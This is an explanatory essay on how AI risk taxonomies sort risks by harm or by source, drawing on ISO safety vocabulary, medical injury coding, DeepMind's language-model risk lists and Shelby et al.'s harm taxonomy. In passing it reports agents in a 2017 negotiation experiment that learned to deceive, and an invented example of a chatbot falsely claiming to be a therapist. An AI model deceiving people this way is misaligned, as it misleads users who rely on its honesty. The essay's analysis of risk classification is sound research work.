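# Sorting AI Risks by Harm or by Cause

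## What it means to sort risks by harm or by source

An AI risk taxonomy is an ordered list of the ways artificial intelligence can do damage. Governments write these lists to decide what to regulate, companies to decide what to test before they release a model, and researchers to decide what to count. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found at least 74 such taxonomies.

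These lists sort risks by harm or by source. A harm-centered taxonomy groups risks by the kind of damage or the kind of people harmed. For example, the taxonomy from AIAAIC, a public archive of AI incidents, has nine main types of harm and 69 subtypes. A source-centered taxonomy groups risks by cause. IBM's risk atlas sorts them by where they originate, such as in the training data or in the model's output. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) notes that the Chinese standards committee TC260 also sorts risks by source.

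Journal of Accountancy's *Elder fraud rises as scammers use AI* describes an 86-year-old woman in Philadelphia who lost $6,000 after answering a call from someone she took for her granddaughter. Sorting by harm puts this case under financial loss to an individual, along with a chatbot's bad tax advice. Sorting by source puts it under misuse, meaning harm that a person deliberately causes using an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts by source and puts criminal use of AI-generated content under "risks from malicious use", in the same chapter as biological and chemical weapons. Both classifications are correct, but the first brings to mind refunds and payment delays, while the second brings to mind limits on who may clone a voice.

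Even a simple statistic about such frauds requires sorting by both cause and harm. According to AARP, the American association for older people, the FBI put losses to AI-related scams in 2025 at $893 million, including $352 million lost by older adults. To produce these figures, the FBI had to pick out cases by cause, add up the losses and then split the total by who lost the money.

### The links between source and harm

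Several steps lie between the fraudster's plan and the empty account, and safety engineers had names for most of them long before language models. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous event as one that can cause harm. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) contributes the risk source, an element that can give rise to risk alone or together with others. Here are the links in order, with the definitions adapted slightly to AI:

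| Link | Meaning | In the telephone fraud | Who sorts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | The actor, system property or circumstance from which the chain starts | A fraudster who wants money | Source-centered taxonomies |
| Hazard | A condition that can lead to harm but is not itself harm | Software that copies a voice from a short recording | Neither, in principle |
| Event | What happens | The call and the payment | Neither, in principle |
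| Harm | Damage to a person, group, society or the environment | $6,000 gone | Harm-centered taxonomies |
| Affected party | Whoever bears the harm, whether or not they used the system | The grandmother, who never touched the software | Harm-centered taxonomies |

The adaptation matters most for the definition of harm. ISO/IEC count only injury to health and damage to property or the environment. Stolen savings qualify as harm under that definition, but a hiring program that marks down women's applications probably does not, and people who write AI taxonomies mostly want to include such cases. They have not settled how far to widen the definition. Khan and Prithula (2026) write in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* that no agreed list of harms exists and that writers rarely define the concept precisely.

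Risk is a different kind of thing from the five links in the chain. ISO/IEC define it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, and the EU's AI Act uses the same definition (European Commission, *Article 3*). ISO's management standard defines risk more broadly, as any effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. The probability of harm depends on exposure to the hazard, on whether the hazardous event occurs and on the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the simplest case, these multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that one pensioner in ten gets a cloned-voice call in a given year, that one in twenty of those believes it, and that a bank clerk stops half of the payments. The yearly probability of loss is then 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0025, and if each loss is $6,000, the expected loss is $15 per pensioner. Because this figure depends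 on the whole chain, the risk doesn't naturally belong under either its source or its harm, which partly explains how two careful people can write lists of AI risks with hardly any headings in common.

Loose vocabulary explains some of the rest. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, found that AI papers often use "hazards", "risks" and "threats" interchangeably. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, point to a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, though a missing fail-safe hurts nobody until something else goes wrong. DeepMind's taxonomy of language model risks, reproduced in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), names one area "information hazards" and another "misinformation harms". The OECD's incident monitor labels each news report an "incident" or a "hazard", and the explanation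 under its entry *AI Voice Cloning Scams Cause Major Financial Losses in the US* (2026) says the label is based on whether the harm has already happened. Electropedia, the official vocabulary of electrical engineering, allows a hazard to be named for either its origin or the harm expected from it, according to its entry *hazard* (2013).

Tracing a single line from source to harm is also a simplification. ISO notes that an event can have several causes and several consequences, and can itself be a risk source. For example, the leak of a customer database damages the customers' privacy and then supplies telephone numbers for later fraud. Where the chain begins depends partly on how far back one looks. Behind the fraudster there may be a firm that sold him voice software without asking whose voice he had uploaded, and behind that firm there may be competitors who would have sold it otherwise.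 An author could therefore name the source as "misuse" or, looking further back, as "competitive pressure". Goal misspecification, where a system's objective differs from what its makers meant, is similarly hard to place. A source-centered scheme would naturally put it at the start of the chain, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies safety engineering to advanced AI, classes it as a hazard.

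### Tests of a classification

People who build classifications in different fields hold them to roughly the same standards. A classification should divide by one criterion at a time. Its categories should not overlap, and together they should cover every case. It should also be useful for a stated purpose. The World Health Organization's *International Classification of External Causes of Injury (ICECI)*, a now-retired scheme for describing how injuries happen, explicitly included two of these standards: a separate axis for each main concept, and usefulness for preventing injuries.

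A mixed taxonomy is a list in which some categories name harms and others name causes, such as "financial loss, loss of privacy, malicious use, software faults." Such a list breaks the first rule, and therefore the second. The Philadelphia call belongs under both financial loss and malicious use. Two clerks can correctly file it under different categories, and anyone who later counts the cases in one of those categories gets too low a total.

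A classification that uses only one criterion still needs rules for cases that fit several categories. A fraud victim loses money and may also lose trust in calls from her own family, so a harm-centered list needs a rule for whether to code every harm or only the main one. A source-centered list needs a similar rule for events with several causes. Any classification can formally cover everything by including an "other" category, but it has failed if that category is the largest.

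The two principles compete mainly on usefulness, and which one is more useful depends on the decision being made. A consumer agency that compensates people needs to know what they lost, and whether a criminal or a bug caused the loss matters less. A developer deciding whether to restrict a voice model needs to know whether customers are abusing it or it is malfunctioning, because a stricter sign-up check won't fix a malfunction.

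### Two criteria in one table

A table can sort cases by both harm and source, using one for the rows and the other for the columns. The ten cases below are invented. "Accident" here covers harm from a system behaving in a way nobody intended. "Structure" covers trouble that comes from incentives and interactions among many actors and would remain even if any one of them behaved differently.

| Harm (invented cases) | Misuse | Accident | Structure |
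|---|---|---|---|
| Financial loss | A caller with a cloned voice robs a pensioner; a fake adviser run on a chatbot empties savings accounts | A tax assistant misreads a form and a family pays a penalty | Trading programs at many banks react alike, and small savers lose in the crash |
| Physical injury | A poisoner plans the crime with a chatbot's help | A dosing tool misplaces a decimal point; a delivery robot hits a cyclist | Rival taxi firms all cut testing to launch first, and crashes rise |
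| Loss of privacy | A stalker finds an address with an image search tool | A support bot shows one customer another's records | (none) |

One can measure whether the second criterion adds anything. Four of the ten cases are misuse, four are accidents and two are structural, so someone who always guesses "misuse" for a case picked at random is right four times in ten. Knowing the harm raises the best possible score only to five in ten. Information theory gives a finer measure: uncertainty about the source falls from 1.52 bits to 1.40 once one knows the harm. If it fell to zero, the columns would be redundant.

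The bottom-right cell is empty only because nobody wrote a case for it. Shops that track every customer because their rivals do would fit there. Other cells are empty because the category definitions rule out any cases. If the top row were renamed "loss through fraud", every case in it would have to fall under misuse, because fraud means deliberate deception. The column would then add no information in that row, and the tax penalty and the market crash would have to move elsewhere. This kind of redundancy can run in only one direction. Every fraud is misuse, but the misuse column also includes the poisoner and the stalker, so the source doesn't determine the harm.

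The cause of a harm can also change how severe it seems. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who are professional AI auditors, record each risk separately from the mechanisms that cause it. For example, a model may leak personal data by repeating something a user typed earlier or something from its training data. Both are privacy risks, but recording the mechanism lets the auditors score them differently. They give the first kind of leak the worst severity score once it succeeds in 60 percent of trials, and the second once it succeeds in 30 percent. They grade the second more strictly because the user who typed the data had some awareness of the exposure, while nobody is aware of a leak from training data.

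### How medicine codes an injury twice

Hospitals and registrars have recorded harm and cause side by side for decades. WHO's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) has separate codes for each. Diagnosis codes cover the body region and the nature of the injury, such as a fracture of the leg. External cause codes cover the mechanism, such as a fall or a traffic accident, and the intent (unintentional, assault, self-harm, legal intervention or war, or undetermined). CDC's *ICD Injury Codes and Matrices* describes both sets. L'Hours recounts in *The ICD-10 Classifications of Injuries and External Causes* that the drafters of the tenth revision, published by WHO in 1992, deliberately kept the two apart by avoiding words for wounds in the chapter on causes and descriptions of events in the chapter on injuries.

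A cyclist who breaks a forearm in a collision with a car is given the injury code S52 for the fracture and the cause code V13 for the collision. Someone who breaks the same bone falling downstairs also gets S52, but with a cause code for falls. A surgeon may treat both fractures the same way, but only the cyclist's case is useful to a road engineer.

The two chapters overlap in places. "Drowning" and "electrocution" each name both a cause and its effect, so the drafters put them in both chapters. In these cases the second code repeats the mechanism, though it still records whether anyone meant it to happen. In 1984 two groups also challenged the rule of one criterion at a time by proposing to code external causes along several axes at once. WHO's advisers doubted that a single chapter could depart from the ICD's basic principle of one axis. The published version nonetheless contains a grid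 for road accidents, with the victim's mode of transport in one position of the code and whatever the victim collided with in the next.

A health service can use diagnosis codes to count injuries and plan treatment, and a prevention program can use cause codes to count crashes and falls. Combining the codes shows how people get a particular injury. In *Traumatic Brain Injury–Related Deaths by Race/Ethnicity, Sex, Intent, and Mechanism of Injury*, Daugherty, Waltzman and colleagues searched US death records from 2000 to 2017 for diagnoses of brain injury and sorted those deaths by intent and mechanism. The overall death rate was almost the same in 2016 as in 2000 (17.3 against 17.4 per 100,000 people), with a dip in between. But car crashes were the leading category only until 2006–2008, and suicide led from 2009–2011 onward. Among Black Americans, homicide led throughout, while among Hispanic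 Americans, falls led from 2012–2014 onward. Brain injury deaths have since risen, to 68,663 in 2023 according to CDC's *TBI Data*.

Firearms were the means in about 97 percent of the brain-injury deaths that were suicides. The mechanism is worth recording even though it adds almost nothing once a death is known to be a suicide. Fraud implies misuse by definition, but the link between these suicides and firearms is a fact about the United States that nobody could have established without recording both intent and mechanism. The link also suggests a preventive measure, which is to keep guns away from people at risk. Joined codes can still be wrong if the underlying records are wrong, and Daugherty and colleagues warn that death certificates sometimes misstate the cause.

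Putting two codes on the same record does not show that one caused the other. *The three-part model for coding causes and mechanisms of healthcare-related adverse events* (Southern, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) explains that ICD-10 gives coders no systematic way to mark which cause produced which harm. ICD-11 lets them link codes in a string. For example, if a hospital gives a diabetic patient three times the usual dose of an antidiabetic drug and the patient's blood sugar drops too low, the string has one code for the low blood sugar (the harm), one for the drug (the cause) and one for the overdose (the mode, or how the cause led to the harm). If the notes do not record a mode, the coder enters "unspecified". If the causal link itself is unclear, Southern and colleagues say coders should not link the codes.

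None of this necessarily carries over to AI. Injury coders have a settled list of body parts and classify events that have already happened. AI taxonomies differ on what counts as harm, and they often cover events that have yet to occur, so both the source and the damage are conjecture. Comparing the existing taxonomies should show what each way of sorting reveals, what it leaves out, and whether a single classification can record both harm and source.

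## The DeepMind taxonomy of language model risks, 2021 to 2023

The standard example of a harm-centered list for language models is *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next, and chatbots run on such models. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) calls the DeepMind list one of the most widely used taxonomies of AI risk. The DeepMind team began the list in autumn 2020 and finished it in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It sorts 21 risks into six areas and illustrates most of the risks with an invented exchange between a person and a chatbot. In one, a user with a sudden headache, nausea and double vision asks whether her health is at risk, and the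 model tells her she is probably hungover.

Despite the title, the risks in each area are grouped by cause as well as by harm. The summary table lists a "Mechanism" and "Types of Harm" for every area, so the taxonomy included both from the start. Some areas are named after the cause and others after the harm.

### Observed and anticipated risks

Weidinger and colleagues mark each risk as observed or anticipated. They list 11 as observed by 2021, including all the risks of discrimination and misinformation, and 10 as anticipated, including all four malicious uses.

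This is probably partly because of how researchers collect evidence. Anyone with access to a model can test it for stereotypes, and researchers had found that OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, likened "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23 percent of test cases. Researchers can observe malicious use only after someone misuses a model, and in 2021 few people outside the laboratories had access to one.

The labels are also somewhat inconsistent. Disinformation counts as anticipated, although the paper describes a student's GPT-3 blog post that reached first place on the technology forum Hacker News, with few readers noticing that a machine wrote it. Stereotyping by "female" assistants counts as observed, although the evidence came from voice assistants, most of which did not yet run on language models.

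### What the names of the areas refer to

The first three columns below paraphrase the 2021 table. The last column applies the terms from the chain of links between source and harm.

| Area | Mechanism | Types of harm | What the name refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity | The model accurately reflects natural speech, including unjust and toxic tendencies in its training data | Justified offense, material harm, unjust portrayal or treatment of marginalized groups | Mostly harms |
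| Information Hazards | The model outputs private or safety-critical information that it found in its training data or can infer from them | Privacy violations, safety risks | A hazard |
| Misinformation Harms | The model gives high probability to false, misleading, nonsensical or poor information | Deception, material harm, unethical acts by people who believe the output, wider distrust | A harm |
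| Malicious Uses | People intentionally use the model to cause harm | Damage to public debate, fraud and other crimes, personalized disinformation, malicious code | A source |
| Human-Computer Interaction Harms | Applications such as chatbots engage users directly in conversation | Unsafe use through misplaced trust, psychological vulnerability, privacy violations, stereotypes spread by product design | A setting |
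| Automation, access, and environmental harms | Widely used applications benefit some groups more than others | Inequality, loss of good and safe jobs, environmental damage | A cause and two harms |

"Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity" comes closest to a pure list of harms. Weidinger and colleagues distinguish allocational harm, where a group gets fewer jobs, loans or other resources, from representational harm, where a model stereotypes or demeans the group. Toxicity fits less well because it is a property of text, and harms people only when someone reads the text or acts on it. The stated mechanism, that models reflect ugly speech too faithfully, doesn't cover the whole area. One of the area's four risks is that models work worse for some languages and groups, usually because there is too little training text. In the invented example, a model explains in English that dolphins are mammals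 but fails on the same question in Czech.

"Information Hazards" is named after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for true information whose spread may cause harm or help someone cause it. A trade secret stored in a model harms nobody until the model reveals it. The name therefore refers to something one or two steps before the harm in the causal chain, which is also where ISO/IEC's vocabulary would place it.

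The name "Misinformation Harms" does refer to damage, chiefly to people who end up believing something false. The harm arises because a model learns which sentences are likely, and likely sentences need not be true. A model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat", so training only on true sentences would not solve the problem. Weidinger and colleagues add that a model that is right 99 percent of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on it.

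"Malicious Uses" names a source of risk, and its mechanism line adds little to the name. Its "Types of Harm" line consists largely of things people do, such as fraud or writing malicious code, so the reader has to work out who loses what. The border with misinformation shows how the taxonomy mixes sorting by harm and sorting by cause. Weidinger and colleagues call false information disinformation if someone created it to mislead, and misinformation otherwise. Suppose a reader comes to believe an invented story about a crime by the vice president. She is equally deceived whether a campaign ordered the story or a chatbot produced it by mistake, but the first case goes under Malicious Uses and the second under Misinformation Harms, only because their sources differ.

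"Human-Computer Interaction Harms" refers to a setting, conversation with a chatbot, and several of its harms also appear in other areas. An assistant with a woman's name and a submissive manner spreads a stereotype, as does a model that writes sexist stories, but the stories belong under discrimination. The cases in this area all involve a person talking to a machine and perhaps trusting it too much. In one of the invented exchanges, a chatbot tells an anxious user that it is a qualified therapist.

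The name of the last area mixes automation, which is a cause of job losses, with lack of access, which is something people suffer, and the environment, which is what gets damaged. The area's mechanism, that applications benefit some groups more than others, explains inequality but not data centers' use of electricity and cooling water, which would be the same if everybody benefited equally.

### Does the mixing matter?

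In *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, the version for a conference on fairness and accountability, Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) describe collecting risks in workshops at DeepMind and from the literature, then looking for common themes. They did not promise to sort by one criterion. They wanted to help people act on the risks, and a mixed list has its advantages for that purpose. Fraud, malware and mass surveillance do quite different damage, but it is convenient to find them under one heading because a developer can work against all of them by limiting who gets access to the model and monitoring what they do with it.

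The taxonomy makes harms harder to count. To find out how many people AI systems have deceived, an analyst would have to add up the cases under Misinformation Harms, part of Malicious Uses and part of Human-Computer Interaction Harms, without counting any case twice.

Rao and colleagues ran into this overlap when they used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort the entries of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The repository's subject categories are DeepMind's six, with adjustments, and a seventh for system failures. The model's labels matched the human coders' on 83 percent of entries. Most of the mismatches were entries it had placed under malicious use (32), misinformation (26) or system failures (22). After looking at them more closely, Rao and colleagues did not think these were necessarily mistakes, because many risks fit several categories. One entry, for example, covers AI-generated content that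 spreads falsehoods, discrimination and privacy leaks. A list sorted only by harm would still have some of this overlap, but a heading for malicious use adds to it.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) similarly criticizes the MIT categories for not cleanly separating cause and effect. Its example is the seventh category, which DeepMind's list lacks, but "Malicious Uses" would have illustrated the problem equally well. It proposes one taxonomy for harms and another for risk sources. Shelby and colleagues instead built a list of harms alone.

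The mechanism lines have drawn less attention than the names. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024), which presents the AIAAIC taxonomy, compares 14 earlier schemes and lists the main features of each. For DeepMind's, it lists the distinction between observed and anticipated risks but not the pairing of mechanism with harm.

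### Where a risk originates

In the discussion of their 2021 paper, Weidinger and colleagues sorted the risks a second time, by what they call the point of origin. They hoped to find similarities between risks and hints about how to reduce them. They list six points of origin, most of which are stages in making a model.

| Point of origin | How risk arises there | Areas that the authors connect to it |
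|---|---|---|
| Selection of training data | The model learns abusive or private text because the data contain it | Discrimination; Information Hazards |
| Robustness of the model | The model reveals sensitive data too easily | Information Hazards |
| Formal structure and training process | Training favors likely sentences over true ones | Misinformation Harms |
| Computing cost | Design decisions and the scale of use determine energy consumption | Automation, access, and environmental harms |
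| Intentional use | Someone applies the model to a particular task | Malicious Uses; Automation, access, and environmental harms |
| Access to applications | Design, price and skills determine which groups get useful products | Discrimination; Automation, access, and environmental harms |

The six points form a small source-centered taxonomy, but they do not correspond one to one with the six areas. Discrimination has two origins and the automation area has three. Human-Computer Interaction Harms has none, although in their summary the authors trace that area to training objectives and product design. The area may be missing from the six points because they do not include product design.

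"Intentional use" is also broader than misuse, so this one point of origin can lead to both fraud and unemployment. A company that replaces its call center staff with a chatbot uses the model intentionally, and people may lose their jobs, but the company need not wish anyone harm.

Weidinger and colleagues warn that a risk's origin is only a partial guide to how to reduce it. There are often several ways to reduce a risk, and a later fix can be more practical than one at the origin. Misinformation, for example, originates in the way models learn, which nobody can change quickly, so Weidinger and colleagues look to policymakers and civil society to make public debate more resilient. Stereotyping by a voice assistant is easier to reduce, because product designers can stop presenting the assistant as female and submissive.

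Downstream fixes, such as filtering toxic text out of a model's output, can cause other harms. The filters of the time flagged harmless text by and about marginalized groups more often than other text, so a developer who looked only at toxicity would have made discrimination worse without noticing. Developers therefore have reason to consider the whole list of harms, even when the fix depends on the source.

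### One example: how a model leaks private data

In one of the 2021 paper's invented exchanges, a user asks for the address and telephone number of a woman who works at Facebook, and the model gives the address. This can happen if someone puts her details online, perhaps without her knowledge, and a developer then collects text from the web that includes them and trains a model on it, which memorizes them. The woman can suffer psychological and material harm, much as if someone had deliberately published her address to intimidate her, even if she has never used a language model.

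This had already happened. Researchers who sampled text from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, estimated that at least 0.1 percent of the samples were word-for-word copies from the training data. Some contained personal details, which the model produced without prompts designed to extract them. Larger models memorize more. In South Korea, the chatbot Lee Luda disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data, which led to a class-action lawsuit against its developer, ScatterLab.

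A developer can step in at several points along this chain:

- Before training, by removing private details from the data. This is the fix at the point of origin.
- During training, with differential privacy, a method that limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the finished model.
- After training, by restricting who can use the model and for what.

In its simplest form, differential privacy requires that adding or removing one person's data change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number the developer chooses. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.105. A result with a 1 percent probability without the woman's data could have a probability of at most about 1.1 percent with it, so the result reveals very little about her. A smaller ε protects people better but generally makes the model less accurate.

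*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) doubted that either cleaning the data or using differential privacy was practical for text from the open web. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022) reported that researchers had fine-tuned only small models with differential privacy, and that nobody had yet established whether it would suit the training of large models from scratch. Restricting access was therefore the easier fix at the time, even though it leaves private information, such as an address, inside the model.

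Suppose the woman's address was never in the data, but the model correctly guesses her religion or sexual orientation from her posts because it has learned how other people with those traits write. The harm to her is much the same, but the cause, as Weidinger and colleagues put it, is entirely different. A leak happens because the model works as a "storage device" for its training data, while a correct guess needs no private data about her. Deleting her records would prevent the leak but not the guess. To prevent the guess, a developer would have to stop the model from making certain kinds of inference.

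Both cases fall under Information Hazards. A person can also lose her privacy by confiding in a chatbot that seems human, which is a Human-Computer Interaction Harm, or when a government uses a model to search for dissenters, which is a Malicious Use. These four cases need different remedies, and the loss of privacy alone doesn't show which one happened. However, someone who sorts risks only by origin has to look in several places to see that all four threaten privacy.

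### What the scope left out and what the sorting left out

The 2021 list has no risks from an AI system that escapes human control. It would be easy to blame this on the attention to harms, but the authors excluded such risks in advance. They left out anything that depends on capabilities several years away, and anything that depends on superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than humans. They also left out:

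- harm that arises in training, such as the working conditions of the people who label data, the supply chains for hardware and most of the environmental cost of building a model;
- models that combine language with images or robotics;
- risks that depend on one specific application.

None of this follows from sorting by harm. A list of harms can include deaths caused by a system that nobody can switch off, and the distress of a worker who labels violent text all day. DeepMind researchers sorted severe risks by cause in 2025, but a list of harms could have included those risks too.

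The DeepMind taxonomy did not always keep to its scope. It was meant to cover environmental harm only from operating models, but the 2022 paper also cited figures for training, noting that most of the available evidence concerned training. Training DeepMind's model Gopher emitted a reported 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as 300 passengers flying from London to New York and back.

Other gaps do come from the way the list is organized, including one that concerns deception. Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which two AI agents negotiated in ordinary language and learned to deceive because it helped them reach their goals, though no human had designed them to. This looks like an early, small case of what later authors would call misalignment, and it was within the scope. But it appears as an example under the risk of exploiting users' trust, in an area whose name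 refers to conversation, so a reader who looked for misaligned systems among the headings would miss it.

Bodily injury has no heading of its own either. It can fall under Misinformation Harms (a user takes the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice), Human-Computer Interaction Harms (a user relies on a chatbot where that isn't safe), or Malicious Uses (someone builds a weapon with a model's help). Rao and colleagues point out that Abercrombie and colleagues later added categories for physical and psychological harm.

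A third gap concerns causes. The mechanism lines mostly trace harms back only as far as the model, its user or its applications. None of them includes pressure on developers to release a model before a rival does. Such pressure can contribute to leaks, false answers and successful frauds, so it spans several areas and doesn't fit well in a table with one mechanism per area.

### The 2022 conference version

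The version presented in June 2022 is much shorter. It keeps the six areas but renames two of them "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion" and "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms". The abstract still gives the number of risks as 21, but there are only 20 headings. Leaks of private information and of other sensitive information are now under one heading. Bad advice that leads users to act unethically is now grouped with other harmful advice, and manipulation by human-like chatbots now has its own heading.

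The definition of "observed" also became stricter, requiring evidence from language models themselves. Disinformation moved from anticipated to observed, and unequal access to the technology moved from observed to anticipated.

The main change in how the revised taxonomy treats harm and source is that it no longer discusses origins separately. Instead, it describes how each observed risk arises, the evidence for it and what might reduce it together. The closing table has columns for mechanism, type of harm, technical mitigation and evidence, so each row links a cause to its harm and possible remedies. For misinformation, the remedies include models that search the web and cite what they find. This arrangement makes it harder to see that one origin, such as badly chosen training data, contributes to several areas of risk.

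The mechanism for Human-Computer Interaction Harms also improved. In 2021 it was only that applications talk with users. The 2022 mechanism, that a powerful conversational agent deceives people or makes them vulnerable, explains how talking could lead to harm.

### Three layers of evaluation

A partly new team at DeepMind, by then Google DeepMind, revised the list again in 2023 to cover systems that produce images, sound and video as well as text. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) drew on several existing taxonomies and again had six areas: Representation & Toxicity Harms, Misinformation Harms, Information & Safety Harms, Malicious Use, Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms, and Socioeconomic & Environmental Harms.

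The later list moved toward sorting by harm. "Human-Computer Interaction", a setting, was replaced by "Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms", which covers manipulation by AI systems and the use of someone's likeness without consent. The list also added harms from training, such as exposing the people who label data to disturbing material. "Malicious Use" remained, the only area whose name doesn't end in "Harms", and it still overlapped with other areas. The brief example for Malicious Use is that AI systems can produce deepfakes, meaning fake but realistic images of people, cheaply and at scale. The detailed version of the list treats a deepfake of someone who did not consent to it as a violation of personal integrity, under Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms. Making such an image to humiliate someone therefore falls under both areas.

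The appendix divides the areas into 21 smaller categories and gives at least one real-world example for 13 of them. Fraud, which was only anticipated in 2021, is now one of the 13 because criminals have imitated the voices of people their victims trust, as in the Philadelphia call.

The larger novelty is a framework for testing. Weidinger and colleagues borrowed an idea from safety engineering, that one cannot establish whether a complex system is safe by checking its parts one by one, because accidents also come from the way the parts, the users and the surroundings interact. They therefore propose to evaluate each risk at three layers, each of which takes in more of the context:

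| Layer | What evaluators examine | Misinformation | Dangerous biological information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system and its technical parts | How often does the system produce false statements? | Can the system output harmful instructions? |
| Human interaction | People who use the system | Do users believe the false statements? | Might a laboratory worker follow them unknowingly, and how hard is deliberate misuse? |
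| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the environment | Does public trust in shared information decline? | How might a new biological hazard spread? |

Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, since the layers are not successive stages. The layers also overlap. When a tester tries to get dangerous output from a model, the result shows what the model can do, and the difficulty of getting it shows how easily other people could misuse the model. Weidinger and colleagues would give the main responsibility for capability to developers, for human interaction to companies that build applications, and for systemic impact to governments and other outside bodies.

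Weidinger and colleagues distinguish the layers by what an evaluator looks at, and they say that the same risk areas can show up at every layer. For example, a false statement may come from bad training data, but evaluators can still study its effect on readers and on public trust. Rao and colleagues, who used the areas and layers to code developers' warnings and reported incidents, instead describe the layers as the context in which harms originate, which suggests a classification of sources. Under Weidinger and colleagues' definition, though, a table with harms in the rows and layers in the columns cross-tabulates harms with where they are measured. An evaluator can use it to decide what to test next, but it doesn't show a developer whether to retrain the model or ban a customer.

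Weidinger and colleagues then filled in such a table with every relevant evaluation of generative AI systems that they and their reviewers knew of up to October 10, 2023, coding each by harm area, layer and type of output. Most were at the capability layer. 75 percent dealt with text, four evaluations dealt with audio, and none dealt with video. Even the better-covered areas had large gaps. Of the 83 evaluations for representation harms, 60 covered only text, and 17 percent looked at associations between occupations and two genders.

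The empty cells did not mean that the harms were unlikely. For example, a speech generator may well sound worse in some dialects because they are probably much rarer in its training recordings, but when the survey closed, there was no tool to check this. Most tests covered text, but nobody had chosen that focus by working out where harm would occur. The authors suspect it arose partly because text systems spread first.

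## A taxonomy built only on harms: Shelby et al.

Some of DeepMind's headings name causes, but Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) set out to classify only harms in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*. They define harms as "adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world". Their "algorithmic systems" include search engines, hiring software and face recognition as well as language models. They call the harms "sociotechnical" because they come from technology and unequal social power together, so technical fixes alone can't prevent them. Eight of the eleven authors worked at Google, and the paper is for people who build products and may know little about harms.

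The list, first circulated in 2022, summarizes other people's research. Between February and July of that year, the team carried out a scoping review, a survey of what a field has written about. They found 85 articles, after removing duplicates, in a large database of computing literature. They found 125 more by following citations and searching the publications of advocacy and professional organizations. They discarded 38, which left 172 articles and frameworks. Two researchers separately recorded how each source described harm, and the team then grouped the descriptions into themes, a method called thematic analysis. About 80 percent of the articles described more than one type of harm.

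| Type of harm | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system repeats beliefs that place some social groups below others | Online ads containing the word "arrest" appear more often in searches for names common among Black people |
| Allocative | A system withholds information, opportunities or resources from groups that are already disadvantaged | Advertisers use race to decide who sees ads for homes |
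| Quality-of-service | A system works worse for some groups than for others | Speech recognition makes 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or someone's health, privacy or control over their life | A man uses a car's app to track his former partner and switch off her air conditioning |
| Social system | A system destabilizes society or deepens inequality | Automated accounts fake mass agreement and sway votes |

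The five types divide into 20 sub-types, which are meant to cover harm to individuals, communities and society as a whole. One system can cause all three kinds of harm. Shelby and colleagues quote a participant in a study of image search, where a search for "thug" returned mostly pictures of Black men. The participant said such results damage Black men, and through them Black families and the whole Black community.

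The names of the first three types were already standard in research on fair machine learning. The review's search terms included "allocative harm" and "representational harm", so it was bound to find them. Only 35 of the 169 codes that the team first assigned to descriptions of harm fall under these three types. The other 134 went into the interpersonal and social system types, which are miscellaneous as a result. For example, a pedestrian hit by a driverless car belongs under interpersonal harm because the sub-type "diminished health and well-being" includes collisions.

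### The argument for starting from the people harmed

Many researchers sort AI risks by what went wrong in the system. Jack Bandy, for example, divided the problematic behavior of algorithms into discrimination, distortion, exploitation and misjudgment. Shelby and colleagues accept that failure-based taxonomies help engineers examine a particular technology, but object that they often do little to help anyone anticipate who or what will be harmed.

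An engineer who looks for errors in speech recognition software, for example, will find that it mishears words. It makes 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers, but if one user in ten were Black (an invented share), the average would be 20.6, barely worse than the rate for white speakers. Someone who starts by asking whom the errors affect will see the gap immediately, and may also find a burden that error logs don't record. Black speakers told researchers that they change how they talk so that the software will understand them, which Shelby and colleagues call increased labor.

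A taxonomy that starts from harm also covers people who never used the system. In the Netherlands, a risk prediction system wrongly marked thousands of families as childcare benefit cheats, and the families lost money. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) cite this case to argue that most risk frameworks take the viewpoint of the companies that build or adopt AI, and that these frameworks check compliance but overlook the people AI harms.

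Several of the harms that Shelby and colleagues collected involved no malfunction. A retailer's analytics correctly inferred that a teenager was pregnant before her father knew. A photo app showed someone at work a picture of their dead mother. The car app carried out commands from a person who had access to it, as its makers intended. A list of failures could include these cases only by stretching "failure" to cover designs that nobody should have chosen.

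Knowing the harm isn't enough to determine the remedy, as with the threats to privacy in DeepMind's list. Shelby and colleagues say they offer no guidance on controlling the harms they list.

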